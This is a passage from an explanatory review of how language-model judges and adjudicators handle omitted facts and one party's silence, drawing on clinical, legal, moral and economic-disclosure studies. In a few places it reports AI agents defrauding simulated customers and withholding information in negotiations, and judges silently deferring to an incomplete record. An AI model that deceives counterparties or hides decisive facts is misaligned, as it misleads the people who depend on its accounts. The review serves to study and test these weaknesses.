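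Some of the misses are forgivable, because 57 of the incomplete copies still had a second full statement of the fact under another heading, where a careful reader would find it. The procedure flagged none of those copies, and the single prompt flagged four.

A physician, who was one of the study's authors, also reviewed ten notes on which the procedure and the best whole-note judge had reached opposite conclusions. Without knowing which conclusion came from which system, the physician sided with the procedure on all ten. This doesn't mean that the procedure is always right and the judge always wrong. The notes came from a pool of 35 disagreements, which excluded every case where both systems were right or both missed the problem, so siding with the procedure always meant marking the judge wrong.

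The cut-offs did not work for notes from commercial products. The single prompt flags any note that scores below 10, which would include 44% of the real notes in which a review panel had found no fault. A clinic would have to set a new cut-off using its own notes.

### A court summary with the right conclusion

Omissions are especially easy to miss when the rest of the text is true. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of tasks that courts might give to AI, includes a Supreme Court decision about a mortgage contract. The court held the contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make the decision. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a candidate summary that correctly stated that the contract was void and why, but left out the court's answer to the appeal court and the evidence of incapacity.

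A lawyer who read only that summary would know the outcome but not which evidence had proved incapacity, so they couldn't tell whether the decision helped a client with different evidence.

The 13 models scored lower on omission than on any of the other seven risks tested. They averaged 0.45 on omission and 0.71 on invented content, measured by macro F1, which gives equal weight to sound and unsound statements and has a maximum of 1. Even GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.53 on omission, compared with 0.93 on invented content. If half of the statements were sound, guessing would score about 0.5 and accepting everything about 0.33, so the low scores suggest that many models accepted most of the incomplete statements.

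The models had to answer yes or no in very few words, which probably made the task harder. In the clinical study, giving a whole-note judge room to reason raised its $D$ on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The Korean models also judged ready-made statements, so their scores don't show how often they would leave essential reasoning out of their own summaries.

### Missing information in moral scenarios

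Someone judging a moral dilemma usually has only the story and must think of what else would matter, whereas a clinical judge can draw its list of facts from a transcript. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with lay people on this and other skills. For each of 12 published scenarios, models and people identified the morally relevant features, weighted and explained them, reached a conclusion, and listed further information that could be relevant. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

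The results give each model a number $\beta$, which converts into its chance of beating the lay answer:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

Four of the six models beat the lay answers at identifying missing information, but only slightly. The highest $\beta$ was 0.22, for DeepSeek's model, which means that raters preferred its answer about 55% of the time.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded language, and mixed the relevant details with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time only Gemini 1.5 Flash reportedly beat lay people at identifying missing information. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five questions.

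The clearest reversal was in picking out the relevant features the story did state. Four models had beaten the lay answers on this in the first experiment, but none did in the second, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of being preferred fell from about 53% to 41%. Kilov and colleagues point out that the writer of a published dilemma has already removed most of what doesn't matter, so the model has less to sort through. The models may also have seen the published scenarios in training. The second experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

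Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than lay people at telling which stated details matter, but better at naming important details that were missing. This is surprising because the two skills seem related. The model may have done better at the second task simply because it suggested more things to ask about.

The lay answers also set a fairly high standard, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario. More importantly, the experiment asked everyone directly what else they would want to know. A model can answer that question well and still give a confident verdict when nobody asks what else it would want to know.

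### An incomplete record

A judge that can detect a problem by itself may stop checking for it when given an official-looking record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with 48 pairs of internet technical standards in which a newer document had replaced an older one. Each judge saw an answer that cited the older document after its replacement, along with both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. The researchers removed sentences that stated the replacement from the abstracts, so the judge normally had to infer it.

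In some conditions the judge also received a line from a register of replacements. When the register was correct, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have done the same. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries, so for those 24 documents the line wrongly listed the older standard as still in force.

| Judge | Texts alone | With the line "in force" | With "no replacement recorded" | Line labelled an unverified note | "In force" plus a warning that the record is incomplete |
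|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers show how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught. Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and in nearly all of the misses the judge made no comment. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping half of the entries.

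The statement "No replacement recorded" was true but restored few of the lost catches. The judges apparently took the lack of an entry as a sign that no replacement existed.

It was not unreasonable for the judges to rely on the record, since nothing suggested that it had gaps. A warning restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude returned to its text-only total, but it had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

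The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 older standards that newer ones had updated without replacing, and the register was correct about all of them. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of these when given only the texts, to none when given the register without the warning, and to 8 again when the warning was added. It seems to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other. A party's own chronology of a dispute might mislead a model in the same way, but the experiment used only a neutral register.

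The reply format partly explains why the judges didn't mention that the record and the texts disagreed. When Shah and colleagues let them report this in a follow-up, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other three judges did so for at most 3.

### When the judge can decline and doesn't

*Cherry-pick Override* measured how often judges use such options. Four models checked factual claims against supplied evidence and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The table shows how often they answered "supported" or "refuted" when the claim was labelled "conflicting" or "not enough information" in the dataset.

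| Judge | Definite verdict on 150 "conflicting" claims | Definite verdict on 35 "not enough information" claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% |

Only the right-hand column concerns missing information. In the "conflicting" cases, the judge had evidence for both sides and chose one. On a second dataset, built from revisions of Wikipedia articles, three of the four models gave definite verdicts more often when information was lacking than when it conflicted, and the fourth gave them equally often in both cases. The models therefore underuse both options.

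These rates come from a prompt that strongly encouraged the label "conflicting", with three worked examples and an instruction not to reduce conflicting cases to "refuted". When the prompt only named the four labels, definite verdicts on the conflicting claims rose to between 59% and 64%.

The judges could often detect the conflict, as they could when they listed the evidence first. When asked in a new conversation only whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims it had decided despite conflicting evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. For claims with one-sided evidence that they had decided correctly, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models' answers were too unreliable to support a conclusion. A system can avoid relying on the judge to withhold a verdict by applying a fixed rule to the judge's findings,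 as the clinical procedure does when it flags any note that lacks a critical fact.

The dataset's labels are open to dispute, and nobody has independently validated them. One claim labelled "conflicting" is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Many careful readers would call the general claim refuted, so some verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable.

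Confidence was little help in finding the errors. A panel of three older models was 90% confident on average when it wrongly picked a side on a conflicting claim, and 93% confident when it correctly decided a one-sided claim. In 13 of the 27 wrong decisions, one model had voted "conflicting" but the other two outvoted it. Letting any single "conflicting" vote block a definite verdict reduced the share of conflicting claims the panel wrongly decided from 19% to 10%, but it also reduced the share of one-sided claims it got right from 78% to 67%.

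## What an interested party's silence implies, and hearing the other side

A checklist can show that an account leaves out a necessary fact, but not what that fact is. If the author has an interest in the verdict, the omission may be a clue to what it is. A company that could easily prove its agent had done nothing wrong would usually do so. If it hasn't, a reader might reasonably be suspicious. Economists have worked out when that suspicion is justified and how strong it should be.

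### Why silence can count against a party

Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) describe its setup in *From Design to Disclosure*. A sender holds evidence, and a receiver decides what to do. The sender can withhold some of the evidence but can't forge any, and she can't commit in advance to what she will show.

Suppose every company that runs a file-deleting agent has an audit of it, with a score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Adjudicators treat each company according to the score they expect it to have. If no company shows its audit, they expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by showing its score. The silent companies then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by showing theirs, and the same step repeats at lower scores. Eventually only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure,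 and silence is as damaging as the worst possible audit. Economists call this *unraveling*.

Reading silence as bad news depends on every company wanting to look better than the silent average. Ali and colleagues study settings where full disclosure gains the sender nothing. For example, if a buyer proves how much a product is worth to her, the seller can charge her that much. Such games can end in partial disclosure or none, so a buyer's silence needn't mean the worst. A party to a dispute may also have an unrelated reason for silence. It may withhold a log that would clear its agent because the log contains customers' private data.

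### When there may be no log

Dye (1985) identified a more general limit. A party may have no evidence, and it usually can't prove that it has none, so a party with damaging evidence can pretend to have none. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat a party with no evidence as one whose cost of disclosure is infinite.

In the audit example, let $q$ be the probability that a company has no audit, and $\tau$ the score below which companies that have one keep quiet. Bertomeu and colleagues build on a condition from Jung and Kwon's earlier work, which reduces to the following when disclosure is free:

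$$q\,(\mathbb{E}[x] - \tau) = (1-q)\int_{0}^{\tau} F(x)\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is a score, $\mathbb{E}[x]$ is its average and $F(x)$ is the share of scores below $x$. The left side measures how far companies without an audit raise the average score of silent companies above $\tau$, and the right side measures how far companies hiding a bad audit lower it below $\tau$. The two are equal at the threshold, so adjudicators treat a silent company like one that scored $\tau$. If one company in five has no audit, unraveling stops at a score of about 31. Companies that scored lower hide among those with no audit, and about 45% of silent companies have no audit.

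The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether deleting the 212 files was harmful, meaning that their owner had asked the agent to keep them. Suppose the adjudicator initially puts the chance that it was harmful at 0.3. There is a 0.8 chance that the agent's log exists, and the log would settle the question. If the log exists, the company always shows it when the deletion was harmless and never shows it when the deletion was harmful.

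Silence is then certain if the conduct was harmful, but has a probability of only 0.2 if it was harmless. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance of harm after silence is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.68.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities that a log exists. Its last column assumes that companies with nothing to hide show a log only half the time when they have one.

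| Chance that a log exists | Chance of harm after silence | The same, if harmless companies show a log half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As the chance that a log exists falls to zero, silence stops being evidence and the probability of harm returns to 0.3. The last column shows that the other assumption matters just as much. A party may have the proof but not realise that it is relevant, which Lou and Shin consider likely for people without lawyers. Silence from a company with a legal department should therefore count for more than silence from the person who owned the files.

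Even at a probability of 0.68, a finding of harm would be wrong about one time in three, so the adjudicator should ask for the log before deciding. Meanwhile, it can still say that the company's failure to produce the log makes harm more likely. If the company answers that no log exists, the adjudicator faces Dye's problem again, because a company with a damning log could say the same. A rule requiring companies to keep logs would help, because a log would be more likely to exist and the company would have to explain a missing one.

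### How people judge when one side is missing

People tend to infer too little from silence. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was likely to be.

Outside information can make an interested party's silence more misleading. In the experiment reported in *When Public Signals Backfire*, senders disclosed less when a public signal was more favourable to them, and receivers who were told nothing moved their guesses towards the signal. The receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. An agent's good safety record might have a similar effect by making its owner's silence look innocent.

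Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested people who knew that one side was missing. They gave 137 students six short legal cases, each with a paragraph of background. Some students read only the background or one side's arguments, while a "jury" group read both sides. Everyone guessed how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly reminded students with partial information that the jurors had seen more.

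In one case, a union representative was arrested for trespassing in a drugstore after refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. He argued that the store had allowed such conversations for years and wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that its contract with the union let it restrict the conversations. A reader given the background and only one of these arguments could have guessed much of the other. The arguments were meant to add no new facts, but the store also said the conversations had been taking up too much time, which isn't in the background.

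A later experiment used two of the cases and showed 203 students videos of actors playing the lawyers. The table shows how many of the 20 jurors the students expected, on average, to favour the plaintiff.

| Arguments seen | Written cases | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Students who saw one side were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave ranges that averaged 10.4 votes wide for the written cases, compared with 11.1 for students who saw both sides. In the video experiment, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6.

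Brenner and colleagues conclude that one-sided evidence made people more confident but generally less accurate, though the evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the written cases, students who saw only the defendant's side were as accurate as those who saw both, and the small difference in the video experiment could be due to chance. The bias was strongest when both sides had persuasive arguments, but this is based on only six cases.

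In another experiment, half of the participants first rated whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Seeing the plaintiff's side instead of the defendant's changed the prediction by 7.1 votes among participants who weren't asked this question, but by only 2.7 among those who were. Participants rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so Brenner and colleagues infer that the bias came mostly from not thinking about those arguments rather than from considering them weak.

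Adding the same question to a model adjudicator's prompt would take one sentence, though it may affect models differently. The students were also predicting votes rather than deciding who was right. More importantly, a reader can imagine an absent party's arguments but can't supply facts they don't know. For example, rating the likely strength of the owner's case doesn't reveal whether the owner asked the agent to keep the files.

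### Do language models read anything into silence?

No known experiment directly tests whether a language model treats it as suspicious when a party could have proved a fact and didn't. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that language model researchers have paid little attention to the theory of how a party chooses what to reveal.

A theoretical paper, *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), describes a receiver that would fail in this way. It carefully weighs all the evidence presented but doesn't consider how the advocates selected it, so the absence of evidence they could have presented doesn't affect its beliefs. It may also treat a repeated item as independent confirmation. A model adjudicator like this could reason well about everything in a company's account and still keep its estimate of the chance of harm at 0.3 after the company had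 failed to produce its log.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and revealed the evidence over three rounds, with the items that favoured the prosecution either first or last. The models' beliefs broadly followed the strength of the evidence, and the order mattered only in part. But the court always saw all the evidence by the end, so the models never had to interpret a lasting silence.

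In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a model plays a prosecutor who can select and slant evidence for a judge. In one complaint, the model plays down location data that favour the defendant and suggests that she could have briefly left a party to commit the crime. The judge still learns that the data exist, so this is an example of emphasis more than silence.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) asks models whether something's absence from the evidence justifies a negative answer or leaves the answer unknown. A name missing from a passenger list shows that the person wasn't aboard if the list is complete, but shows very little if the list is partial. An adjudicator needs to make this distinction, but it also has to consider that somebody may have left the fact out on purpose.

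The nearest evidence on motives comes from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets where sellers know what service a customer needs and customers don't, as with car repairs. Customers could work out from the seller's profit on each service which one the seller would be tempted to oversell, but they apparently considered the price and ignored this incentive. When trading continued over several rounds, sellers got away with widespread fraud. This gives some reason to expect models to overlook a party's motive for silence, but an undisclosed log is a very different cue from a profit margin.

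Model agents also leave things out when they present their own side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that buyers in simulated supply-chain bargaining disclosed private information truthfully at average rates of 48% to 52%, depending on the type of buyer, and deceptively at rates of only 1.4% to 4.0%. In the remaining cases, nearly half of the total, they apparently disclosed nothing. If a model adjudicates disputes between such agents, missing facts may be a more common problem than false ones.

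*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a market where sellers can back a claim of high quality with a warrant, which lets the buyer challenge the sale if the goods fall short. In the paper's equilibrium, honest sellers of high-quality goods always offer a warrant, so buyers should decline any listing that claims high quality without one. This prediction would make a good test, because a model that bought from such a listing would be ignoring what the seller's silence implies.

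A test of adjudicators could use the log example. The tester would state that 30% of such deletions are harmful, vary the stated chance that a log exists, and ask for the probability of harm after the company sends an account without a log. A model that always answers 30% ignores silence, and one that always answers close to 100% treats silence as proof of harm. The tester should also try an ordinary account with no percentages, because a model might apply Bayes' rule correctly when given the numbers but otherwise overlook the missing log.

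Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to deny incomplete unemployment claims, but this doesn't settle what a claimant's silence implies, because nothing in those accounts showed that the claimant could have proved the missing fact.

### What a reply can correct

The simplest remedy for one party's silence is to hear from the other party. The owner of the files can say, "The day before, I asked the agent to keep them", and perhaps attach the message. The owner can also replace "freed space" with "deleted 212 files", or challenge the claim that the agent acted "very sensibly".

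A reply is informative even if it doesn't mention a request. Suppose that an owner who had made one would mention it 90% of the time, and that owners never invent requests. If the company produces no log and the owner's reply says nothing about a request, the chance of harm is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.18.$$

The owner's silence lowers the chance that he made a request from 0.68 to 0.18. But if an owner who had made a request would mention it only half the time, perhaps because he doesn't know the company's rule, the chance falls only to 0.52. An adjudicator should therefore ask the owner directly whether he made a request, since a plain "no" is much better evidence than a reply that doesn't mention one.

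In most disputes, a fact that hurts one party helps the other, who then has a reason to mention it. But hearing both sides doesn't reveal a fact that neither party knows or that both would prefer to hide. Suppose the 212 files contained client records that neither the company nor the owner was allowed to keep in that folder, and that the company's rule doesn't protect files stored without permission. The verdict depends on this fact, but either party could get into trouble by raising it. The adjudicator would have to notice that the rule requires permission and ask whether the files had it, and a checklist would prompt it to do so.

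What the other party can see also limits its reply. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) considers using language models to work out what a contract implies on a point it doesn't address. One party might get a favourable answer with a loaded prompt, but the opposing lawyer can query a model about the same contract, and the court can compare the prompts. This works because both sides have the document. The owner can't query a model about a log that only the company holds.

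### When one side argues better

Even when both parties are heard, one may argue better than the other. Suttle and Lillis's model judges favoured the stronger advocate even though they were given both sides, and people can become more confident in one side after hearing a weak case for the other.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, varied the strength of each side in simulated Chinese civil trials. Models played the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge through five stages, from opening the hearing to giving judgment. Another model instance scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real court's decision on points such as liability and the amount awarded. The table shows the average scores on 30 cases.

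| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| Judge not given the facts the real court established | 4.95 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger plaintiff helps the judge by stating the claims and requested remedies more clearly. But the judge may simply favour the stronger party. If the real courts mostly ruled for the plaintiffs in these cases, that bias would also make the judge match them more often when the plaintiff was stronger and less often when the defendant was. The scores don't show who won each simulated case, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

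The differences may also be partly noise, since the paper reports no scores for repeated runs under the same conditions. Changing only the order of the evidence moved the average by 0.38 points, slightly more than strengthening the plaintiff did.

The experiment also doesn't compare hearing both parties with hearing only one. In the standard condition, the judge received the facts the real court had established along with the parties' arguments, so neither party could hide much by omission. Removing those facts lowered the score by about half a point, which suggests that the arguments did not fully substitute for a reliable statement of what had happened.

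### Summaries that the parties confirm

A system can reduce some of these problems by showing the parties how it has interpreted their cases. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* has been available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it. Each party first confirms or edits the software's summary of its own case. The software then summarizes the whole case, including the parties' positions and a timeline, and both parties can comment on the result.

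The parties don't see the software's analyses of the key issues or its draft award. Only the human arbitrator reviews those, so the parties can't point out a mistake in them before the final decision.

A party that checks a summary of its own case will mainly catch the software's mistakes, such as a wrong date or a forgotten exhibit, but the check doesn't reveal what the party itself left out. If the company's submission didn't mention the owner's request, an accurate summary wouldn't either, and the company would confirm it. The summary of the whole case offers better protection because, as the law firm Dechert also describes, both parties review it. The owner could then point out that the request was missing.

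Summaries might also make differences in the parties' writing matter less, because the arbitrator can read both cases in the same plain style. But a better lawyer would still find better points, and a party that edits its summary skilfully could regain some of the advantage of style. The American Arbitration Association's early results concern speed and cost, so they don't show whether the process leads to fairer decisions.

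A tester could check whether confirmed summaries reduce the advantage of style by pairing polished submissions with equally strong but clumsy ones. The adjudicator would decide each pair twice, once from the originals and once from the confirmed summaries. If the polished side wins less often on the summaries, they are removing some of that advantage. The tester would also need a case in which both parties omit the same decisive fact. Confirming the summaries would not restore that fact, so the adjudicator should question both parties.
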